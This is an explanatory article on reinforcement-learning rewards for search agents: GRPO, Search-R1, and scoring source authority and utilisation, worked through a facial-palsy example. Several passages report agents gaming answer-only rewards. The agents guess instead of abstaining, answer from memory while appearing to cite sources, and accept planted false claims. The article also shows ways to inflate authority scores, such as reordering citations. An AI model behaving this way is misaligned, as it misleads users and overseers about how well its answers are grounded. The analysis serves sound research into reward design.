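# Training search agents with rewards for authoritative sources and for using them

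## How search agents are trained and what the answer reward misses

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries while it reasons and continues from the documents it retrieves. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest scheme, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Some schemes add an authority reward for retrieving documents that rank as trustworthy on a stated scale, and a utilisation reward for reasoning that draws on those documents. *Med-R3* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses both to train a medical question-answering system.

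### From retrieval to a search loop

Retrieval-augmented generation is the older way of giving a model documents. A retriever finds passages that match the user's question and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline as single-turn, meaning that it retrieves once, generates once and cannot rephrase a query after a poor result. A search agent can decide to skip the search, rephrase the query and search again, or use a name from one document as the next query.

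Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, built a version of this loop that much later work reuses. They prompt the model to reason first, then put any query between a pair of search markers and its final answer between a different pair. When the model closes a query, a program pauses the model, sends the query to the retriever, and adds the top three passages to the transcript. The model then continues, and the loop repeats until it answers or reaches its limit on actions. If a stretch of text contains neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a stock sentence instructing the model to rethink.

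In an invented example, a search agent gets a question about a 45-year-old woman who woke yesterday with the right side of her face drooping, including her forehead. She cannot close her right eye but has no other weakness. The agent must name the class of drug that, started now, would most improve her chance of a full recovery. The reference answer is "corticosteroids".

The agent first reasons that a drooping forehead suggests a problem with the facial nerve rather than a stroke. It searches for causes of sudden one-sided facial paralysis, and the passages describe Bell's palsy. With that diagnosis, it reasons again and searches for trials of drugs for Bell's palsy. The search returns a systematic review reporting that corticosteroids improve recovery and that antivirals alone do not. The agent writes "corticosteroids" between the answer markers and stops. The complete record of reasoning,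 queries, pasted documents and answer is one rollout.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Training needs a score for each rollout. Jin and colleagues gave a score of 1 if the answer string matched the reference string and 0 if it did not, with no reward for format or for searching. This rule can reject reasonable medical answers, such as "prednisolone" where the reference says "corticosteroids". Lu and colleagues therefore used a judge model, a second language model that compares the meaning of the answer with that of the reference.

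Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works by comparing several rollouts of the same question. One round goes like this:

1. The current model attempts the question *G* times. Its sampling is random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program or judge model gives each rollout a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
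4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the rollout's advantage.
5. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one.

For rollout *i* with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the agent attempts the facial palsy question in four rollouts. It answers "corticosteroids" in three and "aciclovir", an antiviral, in the fourth. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. Each right answer's reward is 0.25 above the mean, and the wrong answer's is 0.75 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives each right answer an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73.

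The standard deviation used for these figures divides by *G*. Dividing by *G* − 1, as in the sample standard deviation, gives +0.5 and −1.5 for the same rewards. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, so it is worth checking when comparing two implementations.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout opens with an excellent query and goes wrong only at the end, the update makes both the query and the answer less likely.

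When all four rollouts in a group are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the answer from that group. By the end of Search-R1 training, 75% of groups had no variation in reward, according to *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026). Lin and colleagues describe a GRPO variant called DAPO that filters out questions that produce such groups and samples others. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that two rollouts in such a group can both score zero although one found part of the needed evidence and the other found none.

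The division by the standard deviation in step 4 increases the weight of lopsided groups relative to evenly split ones, which becomes important once a second reward breaks ties between right answers. In a group of eight that splits seven to one, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division multiplies every deviation by about three. In a group that splits four to four, it multiplies them by two. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains this bias with the same seven-to-one split. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean and skips the division.

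### Why training ignores the retrieved text

A rollout contains text that the model did not write. If the update treated pasted passages like the rest, a right answer would teach the model to produce sentences resembling its search results, and a wrong one would teach it to avoid phrases that happened to stand in a document. Jin and colleagues mask these tokens, which means that they leave them out of the loss, the quantity that the update works on. With masking, the objective that GRPO maximises is

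$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{t\in M_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

$M_i$ is the set of positions in rollout *i* whose tokens the model wrote itself. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the model in training with its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Clipping limits how much an update can improve the objective by moving that ratio far from 1, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

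Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask. Exact match averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it across seven question-answering tests. They used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a separate value model, but the mask works the same way in both algorithms. *R-Search* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, because they add noise to the gradient, but it trains the model on the evidence notes it writes from them, which are its own output.

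Because of the mask, any reward for good sources can make the model more likely to write the query that fetched the systematic review and the reasoning that came after, but not the text of the review itself.

### Three right answers with the same reward

The three rollouts that answered "corticosteroids" reached that answer in different ways. In the first, the model ran no search and recalled the treatment for Bell's palsy from its training. In the second, it searched once, found an unsigned blog post saying that steroids cure a drooping face, and stopped. In the third, traced earlier, it established the diagnosis and read the systematic review. All three have a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58, so the update strengthens all three ways of working equally. *Search-G1* (2026) points out more generally that a correct final answer cannot show whether the model needed to retrieve anything,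 or whether its answer relied on what it retrieved.

Models can often answer correctly from memory. Jin and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and it averaged 0.276 on the seven tests, against 0.431 with search. Search helped a great deal, but the model reached nearly two thirds of that accuracy without it. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 evaluation questions with retrieval turned off. A DeepSeek model got 36.65% exact match, and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%.

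Agents can answer even hard search questions without reading any sources. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent agents without tools on BrowseComp, a test made to require long web searches. One model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With search available, more than half of each agent's queries started from ideas in its own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search did return evidence for the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. These results show how many correct answers an answer reward would credit without any reading, but they don't show that the reward caused this behavior, because the agents were finished models with varied training.

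*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tests the behavior in the blog rollout more directly. The experiment added short claims to a Wikipedia corpus, each stating an answer to a test question without support, and left the passage that settled the question retrievable. Eight paraphrased copies of a true claim raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. Eight copies of a false claim overturned 66% of the answers that Search-R1 had previously got right. With either kind of claim, Search-R1 made about 1.9 searches per question, down from 2.49. It stopped searching once a passage stated an answer, a habit that earns reward during ordinary training.

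It is less clear how much of this comes from training on answers alone. The model Search-R1 started from already gave way on 61% of questions, so training added only about five percentage points. Training has a much larger effect on abstention. Exact match scores both a wrong answer and an honest refusal as zero, so guessing can only raise the expected reward. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted, using a prompt that allowed it to abstain. In all three runs, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

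The answer reward indirectly favours good evidence, because rollouts that find the right document are correct more often and so earn higher rewards on average in groups with mixed results. But it does so only through that difference in accuracy, and *Grounded Credit Assignment* describes agents trained this way as gaining accuracy without gaining grounding. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to assess whether each stretch of Search-R1's reasoning properly used the text it had just retrieved. Search-R1 scored 0.685 on Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple questions, and 0.564 on HotpotQA, where the answer needs several documents. Another agent, DeSA-7B, nearly matched Search-R1's accuracy on Natural Questions, but the judge scored its use of retrieved text at 0.255.

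### Relevance, authority, support, utilisation and reliance

"Using good sources" covers at least five properties, and rewarding one may not improve the others. Relevance is whether a document bears on the question. Authority is how trustworthy the document or its publisher is, on a stated scale. Support is whether a passage, read on its own, backs the statement the agent cites it for. Utilisation is how much of the reasoning or answer draws on the retrieved documents. Reliance is whether the answer would change if the source were removed or altered.

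The cases below all come from the facial palsy question. Any two columns differ in at least one row.

| What happens | Relevance | Authority | Support | Utilisation | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A systematic review of migraine drugs turns up in the results and the agent ignores it | no | high | no | no | no |
| A patient's forum post describes life with Bell's palsy but names no treatment, and the agent ignores it | yes | low | no | no | no |
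| The agent answers from memory, then attaches a blog post that happens to say the same | yes | low | yes | no | no |
| The agent has the answer from memory but retells the blog post at length in its reasoning | yes | low | yes | yes | no |
| The agent misreads a large trial of antivirals and answers "aciclovir" because of it | yes | high | no | yes | yes |

The fourth row matters most for reward design. A judge reading that transcript would find a source, an argument drawn from it and a matching conclusion, even though the agent would have reached the same conclusion without the blog post. A judge can assess relevance, authority and support from the documents and statements alone, but also needs the transcript to assess utilisation. Assessing reliance requires an intervention, such as rerunning the agent without the source, or a prediction of that run's result.

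All five differ from correctness, and published work often uses one word for several of them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines grounding as a relation among an answer, its citations and the retrieved documents, so the same sentence can be well grounded in one set of results and unsupported in another. An answer checker compares the answer only with the reference. Zhou and colleagues score the "faithfulness" of reasoning to retrieved text, which is closest to utilisation.

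### The rewards that came after Search-R1

Many answer-only agents built on Search-R1, and the survey by Lin and colleagues shows how quickly other rewards were added to the answer check. Many of these rewards concern how much the agent searches. ReZero rewards an agent for trying again after a failed search. StepSearch scores each search by the new information it brings and penalises repetition. IKEA aims for efficiency and reduces the reward for a correct answer with each retrieval. Of the three rollouts, it would give the memory rollout the highest reward and the careful one that read the review the lowest.

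Other rewards depend on what the agent took from its documents. AutoRefine gives a reward when the reference answer appears in the notes the agent distils from its search results. R-Search gives the agent's evidence to a second model and bases the reward on how well that model can answer from it. Either reward could distinguish the memory rollout from the other two, but neither would distinguish the blog from the review, because both documents contain the word "steroids" and a second model could answer from either. None of the representative rewards in the survey's table grades a document by its publisher or by how its authors reached their conclusion.

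Some designers label the right passages in advance. Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions with the supporting passages attached and rewarded the agent for each part of that evidence it retrieved. Their best variant credited the specific search that found the passage, and average F1 (a score for word overlap with the reference answer) rose from 51.25 with the answer reward alone to 54.34. Yang and colleagues likewise reward the agent for reaching a passage they have labelled as the primary source. Both teams worked with a fixed copy of Wikipedia. On the open web, nobody has labelled the passages, so designers who want to reward good sources need a way to grade whatever the search returns.

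## Scoring the authority of a source

An authority reward requires a score for every document the search returns. A designer can base the score on the study design behind the document, links between websites, human ratings of publishers, a list of trusted domains, or a judge model's rating. Except for study design, which reflects the method behind a document's conclusion, these measures mostly reflect who published the document, so they tend to give every page on a site the same score. An agent can then earn that score by trusting a publisher's name without reading the page.

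### Study design

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination introduced evidence hierarchies to medicine in 1979. *Levels of Evidence, Quality Assessment, and Risk of Bias* explains that a hierarchy ranks study designs by how prone each is to bias. A reader finds the name or description of a study's design and looks up its level, without making any further judgment.

In Med-R³, Lu and colleagues gave this task to a judge model, which assigns each document one of six levels. The highest level is for systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which combine earlier studies, and the second is for randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. Then come cohort studies (which follow groups of people over time), case-control studies (which start from people who already have the outcome and look back), case reports, and finally background information or expert opinion. Each document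 needs only one short classification, which can be stored because a study's design never changes. In the facial palsy example, the systematic review would get the highest level and the unsigned blog post the lowest.

The best-known weakness of ranking by study design is that any trial outranks any cohort study, so a trial of 30 patients in which a third drop out would score higher than a careful cohort study of 3,000. Some grading tables therefore add a mark for quality. The one in *Developing evidence-based dentistry skills* uses a digit for the design and plus or minus signs for how well the researchers carried it out. A trial with a high risk of bias is graded 1−, and an excellent cohort study is graded 2++.

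GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) treats the design as a starting point only. Randomised trials begin as high-certainty evidence, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, set out. *Meta-analysis and pharmacoeconomic study of rasagiline versus selegiline*, a comparison of two Parkinson's drugs, gives the other rules compactly. Observational studies start at low certainty. Raters lower the certainty for any of five reasons:

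- risk of bias
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, such as patients who differ from those in the question
- imprecision
- publication bias

Raters can raise the certainty of observational evidence if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or because of how the remaining confounding would probably have affected the result. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from small trials with many dropouts might lose one level for bias and another for imprecision, ending at low, while evidence from large cohort studies with a very strong effect might rise to moderate.

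GRADE does not transfer directly to a reward for single documents. *Towards new recommendations to reduce the burden of alcohol-induced hypertension* points out that it rates the evidence for one outcome across studies, not individual studies. Inconsistency between studies cannot be judged from one paper. GRADE is also slow. In the Parkinson's comparison, two reviewers rated each outcome independently and a third helped settle disagreements. A designer can still borrow from GRADE by asking the judge model about risk of bias and sample size as well as study design, or by using the certainty rating that a retrieved review reports for its own result. That rating matters because, according to *Integration of evidence-based research and practice in preventive and pediatric dentistry*, even a well-conducted systematic review can rest on evidence of very low certainty.

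Published hierarchies also differ. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence* found twelve rating systems that use study design. Eight of them start from a hierarchy, and all eight put randomised trials at the top but order the other designs differently. The Australian hierarchy in *Effectiveness of Pilates exercise in treating people with chronic low back pain* ranks a systematic review only as high as the weakest type of study it includes, whereas under the Med-R³ levels, a review of case reports would get the same top level as a review of trials.

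Guidelines and textbooks are harder to place because the six Med-R³ levels mention neither. A judge model would probably put a textbook chapter under background information, the lowest level. The clinical epidemiologist Brian Haynes's pyramid instead ranks medical resources by how far someone has already digested the evidence, and it places summaries, which include evidence-based textbooks, above single studies. For guidelines, GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the evidence behind it, and *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines* notes that lower-quality evidence can support a strong recommendation. A guideline can therefore be the right document for a clinician to follow and still rest on weak studies. *Evidence-Based Medicine and Good Clinical Practice in Research* treats evidence pyramids as general guides, but a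 reward function applies its levels strictly to every rollout.

### Evidence grades as an adjustment to relevance

A softer approach lets the grade decide mainly between documents of similar relevance. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, built a reranker, a model that reorders search results, for questions about sports rehabilitation. They read abstracts and gave each document a grade by hand. Guidelines and expert consensus got A, systematic reviews B, randomised trials C, cohort studies D and everything else E. The reranker scores document $d$ for question $q$ as

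$$r(q,d) = a\,s(q,d) + u_{\text{grade}(d)}$$

where $s$ is the relevance score, $a$ scales it, and $u$ is an offset for the grade. An earlier medical system, Med-R², used a fixed table that starts at 9 and drops by one for each level. Zhang and colleagues learned their offsets from pairs of passages, one from the reference evidence for a question and one from outside it. Their model gives the probability that the reference passage should rank higher as $\sigma(a\Delta s + u_{+} - u_{-})$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta s$ is the difference in relevance, and $u_{+}$ and $u_{-}$ are the offsets of the two grades. They fixed the offset for grade A at zero and did not allow a lower grade to have a higher offset than the grade above it. A penalty pulls all the offsets towards zero, so with little data the ranking falls back on relevance.

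After training on 983 questions, $a$ was 1.035 and the offsets for B to E were −0.129, −0.258, −0.386 and −0.515. These adjustments are small. If two equally relevant passages are one grade apart, the model gives the one with the better grade a 53% probability of being preferred. For a guideline against an equally relevant grade E document, the probability is 63%.

On 327 test questions, ranking by relevance alone put the reference passage ahead in 52.3% of comparisons. Hand-set offsets with equal steps reached 58.6%, and the learned offsets reached 64.1%. But the learned steps are almost exactly equal, so a hand-set scale with the right step size would produce the same ranking. The gap between the hand-set and learned offsets is therefore weak evidence that learning them is necessary.

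The final answers changed little without the grade adjustment. The share of reference facts they covered fell from 0.830 to 0.822, and a score for matching the question's patients, treatment and other clinical details fell from 0.788 to 0.768. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their grades don't account for quality differences between studies of the same type.

### Links between websites

PageRank gives a web page a high score when other pages with high scores link to it. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) uses it as the reference label for 10,000 web domains. Each label is a whole number from 0 to 9 that describes the publisher, regardless of what a particular document contains. Looking up a precomputed score takes almost no compute and doesn't require a judge model.

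PageRank measures prominence, which is often a poor guide to reliability. In the AuthorityBench data, 34 social media domains averaged 6.00, compared with 5.68 for 378 government domains and 5.64 for 160 educational ones. A reward based on these labels would slightly favour social media over government sites. The education department of Xinjiang scored only 2 because few sites link to it, although it is the official source on its own rules. Yao and colleagues point out that a respected specialist blog can score below a general news aggregator. Some labels also look wrong, such as the 0 for spotify.com, which many sites link to.

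### Ratings and lists of publishers

Human ratings come closer to what a designer usually means by a trustworthy publisher. NewsGuard's experts score news sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as transparency, journalistic standards and error correction. Their main limit is coverage, though. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) could match NewsGuard's ratings to about one million of 6.2 million posts with links on the social network Bluesky, or 16%. Political ratings from another service, Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 13.6%. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

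A search agent will find many sources that no news service rates, such as clinics, journals and software manuals, and the reward function still needs a score for them. A score of zero trains the agent to avoid unrated sites, while an average score ranks them above sites with a known poor rating.

*CRED-1* (2026), an open dataset of domain credibility, combines several signals to fill gaps. Half of the score comes from a site's category on existing lists: 1.0 for reliable, 0.5 for mixed, 0.2 for unreliable and 0 for fake. A rating from Iffy.news and a count of fact-checked claims contribute 15% each, and traffic rank and the age of the domain contribute 5% each. When a signal is missing, its weight is added to the category's. An obscure site's score may therefore depend almost entirely on which list the site appeared on.

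Lists of trusted domains are cheaper and easier to audit. For financial reports, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) counts sec.gov, reuters.com, cnbc.com and companies' investor pages as high-trust, and x.com and seekingalpha.com as low-trust. It recognises an investor page by an address that begins with "investor." or "ir.". This rule is convenient for evaluating reports but risky as a training reward on the open web, because anyone who owns a domain can create such an address.

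*SourceBench* (2026) automatically gives .gov and .edu sites the top score for domain authority, although a university's domain can also host students' personal pages. *JADE* (2026) sorts domains into four tiers and takes a weighted average of the cited sources' tier scores, in which the first citation has weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If an answer cites a government page with a tier score of 1.0 and a blog with 0.2, its average is 0.73 with the government page first and 0.47 with the blog first. Both schemes evaluate finished answers. If JADE's formula were used as a training reward, an agent could increase its reward just by reordering its citations.

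### A judge model's opinion

A judge model can score a publisher that isn't on any list. *DREAM* (2026), an evaluation of research agents, has a judge model rate each cited domain from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities should get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The scores depend on what the judge learned about each site during training.

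Yao and colleagues tested how well such opinions match PageRank. They gave five open models the domains one at a time, in pairs, or in lists covering every authority level. For pairs and lists, the models either ranked the domains directly or scored each one. The table shows rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for the strongest model, Qwen3-32B, on lists of ten domains.

| Judging format | Domain name only | With page text |
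|---|---|---|
| One at a time, scored | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Pairs, ranked | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| Pairs, scored | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| List, ranked | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| List, scored | 74.4 | 63.1 |

With names alone, the format hardly matters for this model. It matters much more for the smaller Qwen3-8B, which reached 42.0 when judging domains one at a time and 71.4 with scored pairs. Ranking ten domains in pairs took about 35 comparisons, while ranking them as a list takes a single call.

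Adding page text usually made pair and list judgments worse. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long texts dilute the model's attention and draw it towards surface features. But for pairs with similar PageRank scores, adding text raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy at choosing the higher-scoring domain from 37% with names alone, which is worse than guessing, to 73%.

The judge may be right in some of the cases where it disagrees with PageRank. Qwen3-14B gave government domains an average of 8.97, far above their PageRank scores, and Yao and colleagues consider those higher scores correct. But it also gave social media 8.44, apparently because it recognised the brands. A correlation with PageRank counts both departures as errors, so it cannot show how well the judge would work as a reward.

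Their other test, which is closer to practice, used 120 yes/no questions they wrote on medicine, science and current affairs. For each question, they collected ten web documents, deliberately mixing high and low PageRank. A filter kept the best one, three or five documents, and a model answered from those. The authority filter received only the web addresses, not the question or the page text. Qwen3-14B answered 76.7% of the questions correctly when the authority filter kept one document, compared with 60.0% for a usefulness filter, 51.7% for a relevance filter and 58.3% with no filter. The authority filter gave the best results for all five models, whether it kept one, three or five documents.

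This is good evidence that authority can help when search results conflict. It is weaker evidence for ordinary questions, because Yao and colleagues chose topics prone to misinformation, and the unfiltered models scored only 51% to 58%, close to guessing. With 120 questions, each accuracy also has a standard error of about four points. The filter was also applied to documents that a search had already matched to the question, so favoring authority rarely meant giving up relevance.

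LLMs' ratings of news outlets are least dependable in the middle of the scale. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that three models reliably recognised the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more balanced. The models also tended to overrate or underrate outlets according to their political orientation. More structured prompts may help. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) turned professional fact-checkers' criteria into separate prompts and combined the answers, which predicted outlets' ratings much better than strong baselines.

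Two recent systems use a judge's authority scores in training, but they handle relevance differently. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trains a small model to choose which agents should retrieve information. Part of its reward is $\alpha\,\text{Rel} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Trust}$, a weighted sum of a judge's relevance and trust scores. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, an irrelevant page from a fully trusted site would score 0.5, the same as a fully relevant page from a site with zero trust.

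Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, avoid this by giving authority credit only to relevant documents. They train a reranker that selects a set of documents $D$ for a search agent. Its reward is

$$P(D)=\frac{\sum_i w_i S_i(D)+\sum_j v_j\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}S_j(d)}{\sum_i w_i+\sum_j v_j}$$

GPT-5.1 assigns the scores $S$, which range from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ apply to criteria for the whole set of documents, such as coverage and lack of repetition, and the weights $v$ apply to criteria for single documents, namely authority and timeliness. Across four research benchmarks, an agent with this reranker averaged 60.1, compared with 57.5 with the best rival reranker and 54.0 with the original search results.

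Liu and colleagues did not isolate authority in their ablations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from it. The judge also takes a lot of compute, because a rollout with five selected documents needs 13 scores, three for the set and two for each document. They list this as a limitation and plan to train a reward model that needs less compute.

### WebFilter: rewarding search operators

*Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes WebFilter, a system that rewards the agent for using advanced search operators instead of scoring the sources. These operators narrow a web search, as when "site:" restricts results to one domain or "after:" restricts them to recent pages. The prompt includes an explanation of the operators and an instruction to prefer trusted domains such as wikipedia.org and gov.cn.

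The source-restricting reward is 1 if any query in the rollout contains any operator on a list, and 0 otherwise. This is a loose proxy for authority. A query restricted to a medical library counts, but so does one restricted to an unsigned blog, or one with "AND" between two words. A second reward, for retrieval precision, comes from a judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It decides whether the answer is correct ($z$) and whether the operators improved the retrieval ($c$), each as 0 or 1. The total reward has four tiers:

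$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ 0.4z+0.2c+0.4F_1 & \text{if the format is right and this sum is not zero}\\ 0.1 & \text{if the sum is zero but a query used an operator}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$F_1$ is the word-overlap score. On the facial palsy question, an agent that answers "corticosteroids" after a helpful restricted search earns 1.0. The same answer from memory earns 0.8. A wrong answer with no overlap earns 0.1 if the agent tried an operator that did not help, and 0 if it tried none. Dai and colleagues illustrate the 0.1 tier with an agent that looks for the Eiffel Tower on Chinese government websites, finds nothing and answers "Roma".

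That 0.1 can have a large effect, because WebFilter uses GRPO and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong and only one uses an operator. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1.73 for the rollout with the operator and −0.58 for each of the others. One right answer worth 1.0 among three rollouts worth 0 would produce the same advantages. Training therefore strongly reinforces using operators on questions the agent cannot yet answer.

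Training did change the behavior. Without the source-restricting reward, fewer than 10% of queries contained an advanced operator. With it, more than 75% did. The effect on accuracy was mixed, as these word-overlap scores show:

| Test | No added reward | Operator reward | Operator and precision rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.2 | 41.4 | 40.1 |
| TriviaQA | 78.5 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
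| HotpotQA | 49.4 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| 2Wiki | 55.2 | 59.7 | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue | 22.7 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Bamboogle | 64.9 | 64.6 | 73.1 |

The operator reward alone changed accuracy by less than two points on five of the six tests. Adding the precision reward raised accuracy on Bamboogle from 64.6 to 73.1 and on HotpotQA by 4.5 points, but lowered it on Natural Questions from 41.4 to 40.1 and on TriviaQA from 79.0 to 77.5. Both of those lower scores are below those of the model with neither reward. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so its gain is about 11 more correct answers. With 512 questions per test, the losses are small enough to be noise.

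Dai and colleagues measured accuracy and operator use but not the authority of the retrieved pages, so their results cannot show that the agent found better sources. Several of these tests also draw their questions from Wikipedia, so a habit of adding "site:wikipedia.org" is unusually likely to help. Restricting a search can exclude pages the agent needs. In one of their examples, the agent found nothing useful when it searched only Wikipedia for an old carpet-cleaning advertisement, but found the product's name in a post after removing the restriction.

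### Reweighting results without training

A designer can also reorder the agent's search results without changing the agent. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its source type. Peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, government 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30.

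Multiplying by weights this far apart nearly rules out low-authority sources, however relevant they are. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.57, and a blog post would need a similarity of 1.14 to match it, which is above the maximum of 1. The learned offsets for sports rehabilitation give relevance much more influence.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their method on 10 health queries and 120 documents, including ten documents they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. They defined relevance by topic, regardless of source type, so the share probably rose because reliable sources in this corpus were more often on topic. The share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose on two of the ten queries. The test was easy because the misleading documents had honest labels such as "AI-generated".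 The weights offer no protection against a misleading document labeled as peer-reviewed.

No published experiment covered here directly compares reweighting with training on an authority reward. Reweighting takes less compute, works immediately, and lets a designer correct a bad weight without retraining the agent. But it can only reorder what the search returned. If the agent searches for "cure for drooping face" and gets fifteen blog posts, reweighting can't add a systematic review. Training can teach the agent to write a query that finds one, but the agent also learns any mistakes in the authority scale.

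### Choosing a scale for the domain

For questions about medical treatments, the best starting point is to score sources by study design, with an explicit level for guidelines and some check on the quality of each study. Study design works less well for other medical questions. In the facial palsy example, the agent first searched for the causes of sudden one-sided paralysis, and a textbook chapter would explain these well despite its low evidence level. A designer could have the judge model classify each query first and apply the evidence levels only to queries about treatment.

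In finance, a short list of domains works for facts that companies must report. A regulatory filing is the natural source for last year's revenue. A company's investor page is a weaker source on whether its shares are a good buy, so the list needs to separate reported facts from forecasts.

For news, human ratings are a reasonable base, and a judge model can score outlets that nobody has rated. Judge models agree with human raters mainly on the worst outlets, so it is safer to penalise only clearly unreliable sites than to reward every step up the scale.

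On the general web, a judge model that scores the list of domain names in one call is probably the best value. On social media, the judge should consider the author and the text, because one platform hosts both specialists and anonymous strangers. Local questions also need an exception. The best source for a town's recycling schedule is the town's own website, even if hardly anyone links to it.

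## Measuring how much the reasoning uses the sources

An authority reward is based on what a search returns, so an agent can earn it by retrieving a systematic review and then ignoring it. A utilisation reward depends on what the agent does with the documents after retrieving them. Designers have measured this in three ways: inspecting the text the agent writes, calculating how much the documents raise the probability of an answer, or hiding the documents and calculating how much the agent's next step depended on them. None of these scores accounts for who published a document.

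### Answering from the agent's notes

The simplest measures work from the text alone. One is Lu and colleagues' measure for Med-R³, the share of facts in the agent's reasoning that a judge model marks as retrieved. Another is the evidence reward in *R-Search*, which depends on how well a second model can answer from the agent's notes. This frozen check model sees only the question and the notes. The reward is the word overlap between its answer $\hat a$ and the reference answer $a^*$:

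$$r_e = F_1(\hat a, a^*) = \frac{2\,|\hat a\cap a^*|}{|\hat a|+|a^*|}$$

The bars denote the number of words. Suppose the notes on the facial palsy question include a review in which corticosteroids improved recovery from Bell's palsy. If the check model answers "corticosteroids", the reward is 1. If it answers "oral corticosteroids", one of its two words matches the correct answer, and the reward is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. If the notes include only the patient's diagnosis of Bell's palsy, and the check model guesses "aciclovir", the reward is 0.

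The check models have only about 3 billion parameters, so that they are less likely to already know the answer. The agent's total reward adds the evidence reward to the word overlap of its own answer. It also includes 0.2 for a correctly formatted answer and, if the agent searched, 0.2 for correctly formatted notes.

In an ablation averaged over seven question-answering tests, the full system's F1 was 58.6. It fell to 57.2 when the agent wrote no notes, and to 53.8 when it wrote notes but received no reward for them. Most of the 4.8-point difference between rewarded and unrewarded notes comes from the harm that unrewarded notes do, since the full system scores 1.4 points higher than an agent that writes no notes. The ablation also removes the formatting reward for notes, so it does not isolate the effect of the evidence reward.

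The notes were useful to other models. On the 2Wiki test, Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.2 with ordinary retrieval and 69.5 with the notes. The much larger GLM-4-Plus went from 46.1 to 78.0. Because Llama-3.2-3B was also the check model during training, the GLM-4-Plus result is better evidence that the notes help models in general.

The main weakness is that the reward compares the notes with the reference answer and never with the documents. An agent that already knows the treatment for Bell's palsy can write it into the notes from memory, and the check model will answer correctly.

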